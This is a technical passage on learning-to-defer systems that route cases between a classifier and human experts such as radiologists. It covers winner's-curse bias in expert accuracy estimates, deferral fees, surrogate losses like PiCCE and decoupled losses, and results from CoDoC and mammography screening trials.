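The system can also overrate the human in a second way, because estimates based on few human answers per group are noisy. Suppose the radiologist is 0.05 less accurate than the model on some group of films, so the system should keep them. The system's estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is unbiased but has a standard error of 0.05, which is about what 64 answers would give. If the estimate is more than 0.05 too high, the system defers the films. With normally distributed noise, this happens about 16% of the time.

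When it does happen, the estimate is too high by 0.076 on average, although the average error over all possible estimates is zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) does the same calculation for proposed changes to a language model. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the measurements of accepted changes are too favourable by about 1.53e on average.

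When a system picks the expert with the highest estimated accuracy, that estimate tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, describes one common definition of its size as the estimate for the selected option minus that option's true mean. The bias grows with the number of options. If ten experts are equally accurate and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.077 on average, so the system favours the expert it overrates most.

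The damage to decisions is often small, however. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies deferral from one model to another and shows that a wrong decision raises the chance of error by the difference between the two models' chances of error. The same holds for a human expert. Wrong decisions are most likely when this difference is small, and then they do little harm. For the group of films above, the expected increase is 0.16 × 0.05, or 0.008 errors per film. With one expert and normally distributed noise whose standard error is 0.05, the expected increase cannot exceed about 0.0085, whatever the true difference. Relying on a single average estimate in the two-halves example raised the error rate by 0.075, almost nine times as much. So a hospital with enough answers for two groups should probably estimate each group separately, even though each estimate becomes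 noisier.

These figures are calculated from assumed numbers, and the two papers on the winner's curse are about other kinds of decisions. They show the direction of the bias in a deferral system, but its size in practice depends on how many human answers the system has and how much the experts really differ.

A hospital can avoid overstating the system's accuracy by testing the finished rule on new cases. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the winner's curse does not affect the evaluation if the procedure that chooses a policy has no access to the test outcomes. This corrects the reported accuracy, but the rule still defers the wrong cases.

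### Letting the rejector be uncertain

A system could also use its uncertainty when deciding whether to defer. Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the rejector return a set or an interval instead of a single decision in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*. Conformal prediction uses held-out cases to choose sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. For a rejector, the set might contain "defer", "keep" or both. A set with both means the data do not clearly favour either party.

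The system can then treat the unclear cases differently. An earlier workshop version by Fang and Nalisnick builds on the one-vs-all loss and reports that abstaining and consensus prediction improve results on CIFAR-10. The later paper extends the tests to hate speech and finds that using the rejector's uncertainty leads to safer decisions. However, abstaining leaves the case without an answer, and consensus prediction takes the human's time even when the classifier would have been right.

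*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also uses conformal prediction, but to measure the classifier's uncertainty. If the set of plausible labels contains only one, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it chooses a human expert from a pool. Whether it defers therefore depends only on the model's uncertainty, so the decision can go wrong in the same way as any confidence rule.

Standard conformal guarantees, like ordinary calibration, hold on average over all cases, so a rejector could be right at the promised rate overall but much less often on the cases it defers. In the two-halves example, an interval around 0.80 that is too narrow to include 0.65 would not reveal the problem.

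### When the same people provide the labels

All of these methods estimate the expert's accuracy by comparing the expert's answers with the recorded labels. In some datasets, both come from the same people. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) uses galaxy images, each labeled by 30 annotators. It takes the majority answer as the true label and draws the "expert" answer at random from the same 30. Okati and colleagues likewise used the experts' most common answer as the true label.

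This can inflate the expert's apparent accuracy, first because the expert's own vote counts towards the label. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree on 37% of cases, and on the rest two agree against one, so a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority with probability 0.37 + 0.63 × 2/3 = 0.79, which is nine points too high. With 30 annotators, the same calculation overstates accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the expert's own vote hardly matters in the galaxy data.

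Mistakes that many people share are more serious, because adding annotators does not remove them. If 90% of annotators give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the images, the majority label for those images is wrong, and the annotators appear 90% accurate on them when they are 10% accurate. This raises their apparent overall accuracy by eight percentage points. The hospital's misleading films, on which most people mistake an old scar for pneumonia, would be an example. Using a panel of other radiologists keeps the expert's own vote out of the label, but the panel may make the same mistake.

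*AltRA-Test* (2026) points out this problem in tests of language models that act as judges. A model that repeats the annotators' errors agrees with them, and the paper calls this a limitation of every test that uses human annotations as the reference. In a deferral system, the classifier also learns from the mistaken labels, so its accuracy may be inflated as well. Shared mistakes could therefore lead to too much deferral or too little. These examples again use assumed error rates, and the true inflation in the galaxy data would depend on how often the volunteers make the same mistake.

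If no independent truth exists, agreement among the annotators still gives an upper limit on their accuracy. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) proves that the average accuracy of K annotators is at most

√( (1/K²) · Σ_i Σ_j P(annotators i and j agree) )

provided that each annotator is at least as likely to be right when another one is. If any two of 30 annotators agree 80% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 0.90. But shared mistakes increase agreement too, so a high limit does not mean that the annotators are accurate. For a skin lesion, a biopsy can settle the question. For hate speech, it is hard to say what would.

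## Deferral costs and rules added to a finished model

A radiologist's time costs money, so a hospital will usually want a deferral fee c in its system loss. Adding a fee to the softmax loss can make the classifier much worse, especially when there are many labels. The hospital can avoid this by training the classifier without the fee and adding the deferral rule afterwards.

### How a fee weakens the classifier

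With a fee c between 0 and 1, deferring costs c + 1{m ≠ y}. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each action by the largest cost on that case minus the action's own cost. When the expert is right, the true label therefore has weight 1, deferring 1 − c and the wrong labels 0. When the expert is wrong, the true label has weight 1 + c, every wrong label c and deferring 0. The loss on a case is

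−log p_y − (1 − c) · 1{m = y} · log p_⊥ − c · 1{m ≠ y} · Σ_j log p_j

where the sum runs over all K labels. The last term is smallest when the labels have equal shares. This is a form of label smoothing, a technique that gives every label some weight during training so that a network does not become overconfident. Here the amount of smoothing grows with the number of labels. With a fee of 0.1 and 100 labels, the weights on a case that the expert gets wrong add up to 11, and only 1.1 of this is on the true label.

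Averaged over the cases at x, label y has weight η_y(x) + c · (1 − a(x)) and deferring has weight (1 − c) · a(x). Deferring has the largest weight when a(x) − max_y η_y(x) is more than c, so the minimum still gives the optimal decision. But the shares have to add up to 1, so the network's share for each action is its weight divided by

1 + (1 − c) · a(x) + K · c · (1 − a(x))

Unless the expert is always right, this total grows with K and the differences between the shares shrink. Suppose label A has probability 0.70, label B has probability 0.30, and the expert is right with probability 0.60.

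| Fee | Number of labels | Share of A | Share of B | Share of deferring | Impossible labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.96 |

The system correctly answers A in every row. But with 1,000 labels, A leads B by only 0.01, so a network trained on limited data can easily rank them in the wrong order.

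Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) identified this problem in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a larger network as the expert. As the fee rose, the small network underfit, and its accuracy fell markedly even on its training images. Their version of the loss smooths the labels on every case, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's original smooths them only where the expert is wrong, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect for the original. They found similar underfitting when they extended the one-vs-all loss to include a fee.

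### Removing the smoothing from joint training

The weight c · (1 − a(x)) has a purpose, because it makes the comparison between answering and deferring come out right. But only the most likely label needs it, since that is the label the system compares with deferring. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, therefore add it to that label alone. The most likely label is unknown during training, so they use whichever label currently has the largest share. The softmax loss becomes

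−log p_y − (1 − c) · 1{m = y} · log p_⊥ − c · 1{m ≠ y} · log max_j p_j

At the minimum, the total weight is 1 + (1 − c) · a(x) + c · (1 − a(x)), which does not depend on K. In the example above, A's share is 0.47 and B's is 0.19, whether there are two labels or 1,000. Liu, Cao and colleagues prove that this loss is Bayes-consistent, and that the same correction works for the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax.

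The correction was tested on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. The table shows the system loss, including fees, averaged over five runs and multiplied by 100.

| Fee | Softmax | Softmax, corrected | One-vs-all | One-vs-all, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 |
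| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 42.7 | 24.0 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 |

At a fee of 0.4, the original and corrected softmax systems both deferred about 12–13% of the images, so fees added about 5 points to each system's total. Nearly all the difference between them therefore comes from errors, which affected about 30% of images with the original loss and 20% with the corrected one. As the formula predicts, the correction helped less on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. There, with the same fee and the standard training images, it lowered the softmax system's loss from 19.2 to 15.2.

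Liu, Cao and colleagues did not compare their loss with post-hoc methods, saying that these require extra retraining. Some do, but others can handle a new fee without retraining. The corrected loss, by contrast, contains the fee, so it needs a full training run for each new value.

### Fitting the rule to a fixed predictor

Post-hoc deferral adds a deferral rule to a predictor that is already trained. Mao and colleagues call this the two-stage scenario, which also covers routing among several experts. The rule must estimate how much the classifier's expected loss at input x exceeds the expert's, and compare this difference with the fee for deferring.

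Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, threshold correction, trains one network without the fee, using cross-entropy for the labels and a binary loss for whether the expert is right. It then defers when the estimated expert accuracy exceeds the largest label probability by at least the fee c. Since c appears only in this step, one trained network works for any fee. They prove that the system loss is close to optimal if both sets of estimates are accurate.

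The second method freezes the classifier's label scores and trains only a deferral score s(x), with the loss

1{h(x) ≠ y} · log(1 + exp(−s(x))) + (c + 1{m ≠ y}) · log(1 + exp(s(x)))

The first term pushes the score up when the classifier is wrong. The second pushes it down by an amount that depends on the fee and whether the expert is wrong. The system defers when the score is positive. At the minimum, 1/(1 + exp(−s(x))) equals the classifier's chance of error divided by the sum of the classifier's chance of error, the expert's chance of error and the fee. For the hospital's unusual films, where the model's chance of error is 0.30 and the radiologist's is 0.12, this value is 0.58 at a fee of 0.1, so the system defers. At a fee of 0.2 the value is 0.48, so the model answers. The fee cannot make the classifier less accurate, but changing it requires retraining the deferral score.

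Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. The experts were again networks, each trained on only some of the classes (on ImageNet, only dogs). Both methods beat the softmax and one-vs-all losses at most deferral rates, most clearly when the fee was high and the system deferred little. With high fees, the older losses did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Threshold correction was slightly better than training a new deferral score on these images, but worse on synthetic data with linear classifiers, which could not estimate the label probabilities well.

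A third approach directly estimates the difference between the expert's accuracy and the model's. Each training case gets a score of 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score at x is the expert's accuracy minus the model's, so a regression of the score on x estimates the difference used in the rule. But most scores may be zero. If the model and the radiologist err independently on the routine films, exactly one of them is right on only about 13 films in 100.

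### Density-ratio losses

Soen and colleagues reach the same comparison differently. They give more weight to the cases where the model does well, without moving too far from the real distribution of cases, and then do the same for the expert. The system should defer a case if it has much more weight in the expert's distribution than in the model's.

When the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, limits the reweighting, each input's weight is proportional to exp(−L/γ). Here L is the expected loss at that input, and γ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the loss counts. Apart from a constant, the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's is

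exp( (expert's expected loss − model's expected loss) / γ )

The optimal rule is to defer exactly when this ratio is at most exp(−c/γ). With γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.13 for the hospital's routine films, 0.70 for the unusual ones and 1.22 for the misleading ones. A fee of c = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.82, so the system defers the unusual films. A fee of c = 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.67, so the system defers nothing.

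In practice, the expected losses are unknown, because each input usually appears only once with a single label. Soen and colleagues therefore weight each training case by exp(−loss/γ), using the observed loss. Every case enters the training data twice, once labelled "model" with the model's weight and once labelled "expert" with the expert's weight. A scorer learns to distinguish the two copies from x alone. Inputs where the expert does better get low scores, and the system defers cases that score below a threshold. To defer 10% of cases, one sets the threshold at the 10th percentile of scores on held-out data. Changing this percentage doesn't require retraining, but changing γ does.

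This shortcut can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose the loss counts errors and γ = 0.5. In one group of cases, the model is right 30% of the time and the expert 40%. In a second group, the model is right 78% of the time and the expert 95%. Deferring the second group would improve accuracy more, but the first group has the lower ratio (0.82 versus 0.85), so a hospital with a small budget would defer the first group. For error counts, Soen and colleagues prove consistency at any single fee, but a nonzero fee requires different temperatures for the model and the expert. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover moving the threshold afterwards.

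It mattered little in their experiments. They used CIFAR-100 and sets of small medical images, with larger networks as the experts, and varied the threshold of a fixed scorer. On clean data, all the methods did about equally well. When they corrupted the training data, for example by flipping labels or giving the expert few examples of some classes, their method usually came first or second. Direct regression on the difference beat it in two of these settings but failed badly in another, possibly because of overfitting. Soen and colleagues trained the deferral rules on cases that the classifier had not seen, which avoids the overfitting that stopped the mixture-of-experts loss from deferring.

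### CoDoC

All these experiments used simulated experts. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, instead tested a post-hoc rule on clinicians' recorded readings. Their system, CoDoC, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, is designed for diagnostic software that hospitals cannot modify for regulatory or commercial reasons. For each past case, it needs only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say it typically needs a few hundred cases and no access to the images.

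CoDoC estimates the effect of deferring at each score. If the software calls a mammogram positive, deferring changes the result only when the clinician would call it negative. That change helps the woman if she is healthy and harms her if she has cancer. CoDoC estimates how common each situation is at that score, weights them by the importance of avoiding false alarms and missed cancers, and defers if the benefit outweighs the harm. For mammograms that the software calls negative, it makes the reverse comparison. Because few cases have any particular score, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. On a small American dataset, this approach worked better than searching for the thresholds that performed best on past cases. On large datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

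The resulting rule usually defers cases whose scores fall in a middle band, which a single confidence threshold cannot always do. In the hospital example, the band could include the unusual films, where the model's confidence is 0.70, and exclude the misleading ones, where it is 0.60. But CoDoC must still treat films with the same score alike.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. This process found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the other women. With CoDoC deferring to the same process, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, and the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. The clearance rates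 imply a fall in false positives closer to 20%. For women over 70, the software raised many more false alarms than the first reader did. CoDoC deferred more often for these women without knowing their ages, but it still cleared a smaller share of healthy women than the reader did.

On a dataset from New York, CoDoC matched the sensitivity of a single radiologist, raised the share of healthy women cleared from 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the number of readings. However, the test set included only about 30 cancers, so the evidence on missed cancers is weak.

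CoDoC does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also applied it to five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It reduced false positives for three of the programs but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. Even a very flexible rule fitted directly to the test data barely improved on them. This suggests that the scores from those two programs contain too little information about where the radiologists do better, although a rule that also used the image might still find such cases.

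### From recorded readings to real patients

These are simulations on old data. The readers had seen the full range of mammograms, and the researchers looked up their readings of the films CoDoC would have deferred. In a clinic using CoDoC, readers would see mostly the films with uncertain scores and might read them differently. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies, but no trial of CoDoC itself seems to have appeared.

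The closest prospective test is a Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues of software that clears low-risk mammograms without a human reading. The trial included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, and the software also assisted the radiologists who read the remaining examinations, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency. Radiologists' workload fell by 62% for standard digital mammograms and by 66% for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional technique. For standard mammograms, the system found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, so most of the additional recalls were probably false alarms. Detection and recall rates were stable for tomosynthesis. Workload fell by about as much as with CoDoC, but the trial did not reproduce CoDoC's simulated reduction in false alarms. The comparison is loose because the Spanish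 rule used different software and did not estimate where radiologists make mistakes.

A larger Swedish trial, described in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, randomly assigned over 100,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with software. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial tested how to allocate radiologists' time, not how well software performs alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports using software as a second reader and to save work, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Any deferral system needs evidence that supports autonomous use, because it decides some cases without a human.

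### Choosing between post-hoc rules and joint training

A post-hoc rule is the only option when nobody may change the predictor, and it takes much less compute than joint training when the predictor is large. It is also easier to adjust when staffing changes. If two radiologists are on leave, a hospital can raise the threshold for deferral that morning, whereas a jointly trained system with a deferral penalty in its loss would need retraining.

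Joint training can still specialise a small classifier, which a post-hoc rule cannot do, but the best specialisation depends on the fee. In the earlier example, the expert is always right on a group that makes up 60% of cases. The ordinary classifier was right on 70% of cases in every group, while the specialised one was right on 50% of the expert's group and 95% of the other cases. If each system uses the best deferral rule for its classifier, the specialised classifier gives the lower system loss until the fee reaches about 0.47. Above that, the ordinary classifier is better because the fee is too high to justify deferring the expert's group. A hospital that expects moderate, stable fees could therefore benefit from joint training with a small model.

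There is little direct evidence on whether post-hoc rules or joint training works better with human experts. Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two only on losses that lead to underfitting, and they used neural networks as the experts. Dvijotham and colleagues used clinicians' readings, but they could not retrain the commercial software to see what joint training would have added.

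## Choosing among several experts with different skills

A hospital usually has several radiologists, who are good at different films. With J experts, the rejector has J + 1 options: r(x) = 0 keeps the case for the classifier, and r(x) = j sends it to expert j. Let a_j(x) be expert j's accuracy at x. One can still minimise the system loss separately for each x, so the optimal rule finds the expert with the highest a_j(x) and defers to that expert when

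max_j a_j(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x)

Otherwise, the classifier answers with the most likely label. If expert j charges a fee c_j, a_j(x) − c_j replaces a_j(x).

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example hires a second radiologist, who has seen many old scars. The figures are again invented.

| Group | Share of films | Model | First radiologist | Second radiologist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
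| Routine | 60% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Model |
| Unusual | 25% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.75 | First radiologist |
| Misleading | 15% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Second radiologist |

The second radiologist's overall accuracy is 0.818, lower than the first radiologist's 0.835 and the model's 0.841. But giving the misleading films to the second radiologist raises the system's accuracy from 0.886 to 0.916. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which expert to hire and when to defer.

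### One output for each expert

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* extends Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss by giving the network a separate deferral output for each expert. If p_⊥j is the share for deferring to expert j, the loss on a case is

−log p_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log p_⊥j

Every expert who is right adds one term. The loss is Bayes-consistent, and at its minimum the shares are

p_y = η_y(x) / (1 + Σ_i a_i(x))

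p_⊥j = a_j(x) / (1 + Σ_i a_i(x))

As with one expert, the best action gets the largest share. The one-vs-all loss extends to several experts in the same way, with one yes-or-no question for each label and one for each expert.

The consistency bound that Mao and colleagues proved for cross-entropy gets weaker as the number of experts, J, grows. It limits the excess system loss to √2 · (J + 1) times the square root of the surrogate's excess loss. With ten experts instead of one, the surrogate loss has to be about 30 times closer to its minimum to guarantee the same limit on excess system loss.

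The softmax loss also ties the experts' estimated accuracies together, because the estimate for expert j is p_⊥j / (1 − Σ_i p_⊥i). An error in p_⊥j therefore changes the estimates for all the other experts. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts. One always guessed, while the other three were right on half of the classes with a probability that ranged from 20% to 95% across runs. As these three improved, the softmax estimate for the guesser generally became less accurate, while the one-vs-all estimate stayed accurate.

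In further tests, the pool grew from two to ten experts, most of them simulated and a few taken directly from human annotations. On skin lesions and galaxies, the softmax system was sometimes less accurate than a classifier with no experts, but the one-vs-all system was always at least as accurate as that classifier.

### Why adding good experts can hurt

Adding an expert can make a trained system worse, even though it cannot hurt an optimal system, which can ignore the new expert. The formula for the shares may explain why. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and every expert is right with probability 0.8.

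| Number of experts | Share of the best label | Share of each other label | Share of each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.089 |

The classifier should answer in both cases. But with ten experts, the best label's share is only 0.1, and its lead over each expert shrinks from 0.056 to 0.011. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When More Experts Hurt* that this flattening makes the classifier underfit. This underfitting happens without a deferral fee, unlike the kind in the previous section, and the correction for fees does not remove it.

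Flattening is probably not the whole explanation, because the best label still has 18 times the share of each other label. A network that reached the minimum of the loss would separate the labels just as clearly with ten experts as with one. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* examines training instead. The softmax loss puts extra weight on easy cases even with one expert, and this effect grows with the number of experts. If six of eight experts are right on a case, that case has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary classification.

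Liu and colleagues measured how adding experts increased errors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. They simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds. Each expert was right on 88% of images of those breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Going from four experts to 20 raised the softmax system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, and the one-vs-all system's from 45.8% to 66.6%. The softmax classifier still classified about 89% of images itself, so most of the softmax system's extra errors were the classifier's rather than the experts'.

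This result partly reverses the earlier comparison, in which one-vs-all did better than softmax. The earlier tests had at most ten experts and far fewer classes, so one-vs-all may not be a safe choice for a large problem.

### Counting only one correct expert

Liu and colleagues propose a loss called PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". When several experts are right, it counts only the one with the largest share:

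−log p_y − log max_{j: m_j = y} p_⊥j

The loss has at most two terms, however many experts there are, and the second is zero if no expert is right. At the loss's minimum, each label's share is η_y(x) / (1 + V(x)), where V(x) is the probability that at least one expert is right. If the ten experts in the example make independent errors, V(x) is almost 1 and the best label's share is 0.45 instead of 0.1.

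PiCCE avoids jumps in the loss by picking only from the experts who were right. A simpler method would pick the expert with the largest share first and then check whether that expert was right. But its loss would jump whenever the largest share passed between an expert who was right and one who was wrong, which would make gradient descent unreliable.

The table shows system error rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Eight professional annotators labelled the microscope images in the mouse bone data, so all the experts for that dataset are people. For the colon tissue data, two experts are pathologists and any others are simulated.

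| Data | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 simulated | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet | 20 simulated | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| Mouse bone | 2 people | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| Mouse bone | 8 people | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |
| Colon tissue | 2 people | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
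| Colon tissue | 2 people, 6 simulated | 3.35 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 1.02 |

PiCCE removes most of the damage. On ImageNet, going from four to 20 experts gives 80 more breeds a specialist who is 13 points more accurate than the other dog experts. These breeds make up about 8% of the images, so even a perfect choice of expert would gain only about one point. The softmax version of PiCCE gained 0.8 points.

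The mouse bone results are the best evidence that the problem also occurs with human experts. Adding six more annotators made both older systems worse and both PiCCE systems better. PiCCE with softmax also left 61% of the images to the classifier, compared with 44% for ordinary softmax. But on colon tissue, its error rate rose as simulated experts joined, so PiCCE does not always prevent the decline.

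PiCCE also has a weaker guarantee than the softmax loss. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if adding the most accurate expert to any group of other experts raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding anyone else would. It is easy to construct a case where this condition fails, although Liu and colleagues call it mild.

Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 at some input x. One expert always gives the first label and another always gives the second. A third has extra information and is right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. The optimal rule defers to the third expert. But one of the first two is always right, and PiCCE's loss is lowest when these two account for all the correct answers, which leaves the third expert with a share of zero and makes the system right 55% of the time. Minimizing the ordinary softmax loss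 would give the third expert the largest share.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* identifies a related problem in how PiCCE is trained. When two experts are both right, PiCCE raises the score of the one who is already ahead and lowers the other's. A small random lead at the start can therefore grow until the system never uses the second expert. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist.

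### Separate estimates for labels and experts

The solution that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* proposes is to stop labels and experts from competing for the same total. Its "decoupled" loss uses a softmax for the labels alone, with probabilities q_y, and a separate number u_j between 0 and 1 for each expert:

−log q_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − u_j) ]

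The constant λ sets the weight of the expert terms. At the minimum of the loss, q_y = η_y(x) and u_j = a_j(x), and the system defers when the largest u_j exceeds the largest q_y. In the example above, the best label gets 0.9 and every expert gets 0.8, whether there is one expert or ten. The label term comes from Cao and colleagues' asymmetric softmax, and the expert terms come from the one-vs-all loss.

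The loss has a consistency bound whose constant is the larger of 2√2 and √(2J/λ). As experts are added, the constant stays the same only if λ grows in proportion to J. With λ = 1 and ten experts, the constant is about 4.5, compared with 15.6 in the bound for the softmax loss, though the two bounds measure the excess of different losses.

The paper compares this loss with five others and finds a weakness in each. The table gives system accuracy in percent. In the first two columns of results, the experts are simulated and mostly right on the same CIFAR-10 images. In the last column, they are 20 human annotators from CIFAR10H.

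| Loss | Weakness | 8 simulated | 32 simulated | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | – | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| One-vs-all | Label probabilities need not add up to 1 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 95.6 |
| PiCCE | Lowers the scores of some correct experts | 85.8 | 85.9 | 95.3 |
| Asymmetric softmax | Errors about experts affect the label scores | 86.0 | 78.3 | 94.9 |
| Softmax | Extra weight on cases that many experts get right | 81.5 | 71.2 | 95.1 |
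| Mean absolute error | Tiny gradients on the worst mistakes | 70.3 | 70.3 | 94.8 |

With simulated experts, only the decoupled system beat a classifier trained alone, which was right on about 91% of images. With human annotators, the systems trained with the best and worst losses were only 1.3 points apart in accuracy, and the results for each loss varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points depending on which annotators were in the pool. Accuracy differed more among the classifiers than among the full systems. With 20 annotators, the asymmetric softmax classifier was right on only 47% of images on average, but most of its mistakes didn't affect the system's accuracy because the system deferred those images to annotators. PiCCE's classifier was as good as the decoupled one, at 89%.

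PiCCE did much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. It probably does badly when the experts are nearly identical, because they are so often right on the same cases. Liu and colleagues did not test the decoupled loss, so it is unclear whether that or PiCCE would do better on the mouse bone images.

A third test, on forest cover data, used five pretrained models as experts. The decoupled system was right on 93.4% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But its own classifier would have been right on 94.1% if it had answered every case. Deferring therefore lowered the accuracy, which shows that good estimates at the minimum of the loss do not guarantee good deferrals.

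Decoupling also prevents a small classifier from specialising in the cases it will keep, because the label term, as with the asymmetric softmax, does not depend on what the experts do. These experiments do not measure this drawback.

The mean absolute error did worst in this comparison, although it has some of the strongest guarantees. With several experts, the loss is

1 − p_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · p_⊥j

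Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that this surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent (for model classes closed under scaling). The version with logarithms, RealizableSurrogate, does not extend in this way. Their general formula weights the true label's term by one minus the number of correct experts, which is negative when two or more experts are right. With a logarithm, the loss could then fall without limit as the true label's share approached zero.

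On synthetic data with two simulated experts and a linear solution that makes no errors, a newer loss reached nearly 100% accuracy, while two earlier losses did not come close. The trade-off between strong guarantees and ease of training is therefore the same as with a single expert.

### Asking several experts at once

If experts cost little to consult, the system can ask several and combine their answers. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* uses conformal prediction to choose a set of experts that should contain the best one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The size of the set varies from case to case.

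The simplest version ranks the experts by estimated accuracy. On each held-out case, the system adds up the estimates from the top of the ranking until it has included every expert who was right. The 90th percentile of these totals becomes the limit, and on a new case the system adds experts in order until their total reaches it. This works badly when weak experts are sometimes right by luck, because including them raises the totals, and therefore the limit, so the sets of experts become too large.

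A second version keeps expert j if

â_j(x) + β · (â_j(x) − κ) > 1 − τ

where â_j(x) is the estimated accuracy. The constant κ is set so that correct experts rarely have estimates below it, and β is tuned to keep the sets small. The threshold τ comes from held-out cases and limits the average share of correct experts that the set leaves out.

The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts. For any given image, a few of them were always right on its class. The second version identified these experts almost perfectly. When the pool had only one or two of them, a majority vote of the experts it chose was right about 90% of the time, while a vote of the five highest-ranked experts was right less than 80% of the time. With three or more, the two votes were equally accurate, since three reliable experts are a majority of five.

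The guarantee covers only which experts are in the set, so a majority vote can still be less accurate than the best expert in it. Suppose there are two labels and the set contains three experts who err independently, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time, while the best expert alone is right 90% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of that expert's accuracy would avoid this, because the best expert would then outvote the other two.

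*Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that consults the k experts with the lowest expected costs, and a variant that chooses k separately for each case. But the k best individuals do not always make the best group. Three radiologists who are each right 80% of the time and err independently are right 89.6% of the time by majority vote, while three who are each right 85% of the time but always make the same mistakes stay at 85%. To choose the best group, the system would need to know how the experts' errors overlap as well as how accurate each expert is.

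Fees also affect how many radiologists the hospital should ask. If each opinion costs 0.05, asking all three independent radiologists instead of one adds 0.10 in fees and removes only 0.096 errors per film, so the hospital should ask just one.

### Routing among predictors that are already trained

In the two-stage setting, the trained classifier counts as one more expert, and the system learns only a router that scores each expert and picks the one with the highest score. Mao and colleagues introduced a loss with consistency bounds for this setting in 2023. In 2025, they explained that this loss is not realizable-consistent when the penalty for choosing an expert is that expert's error, so training with it can fail to find a perfect router even when one exists.

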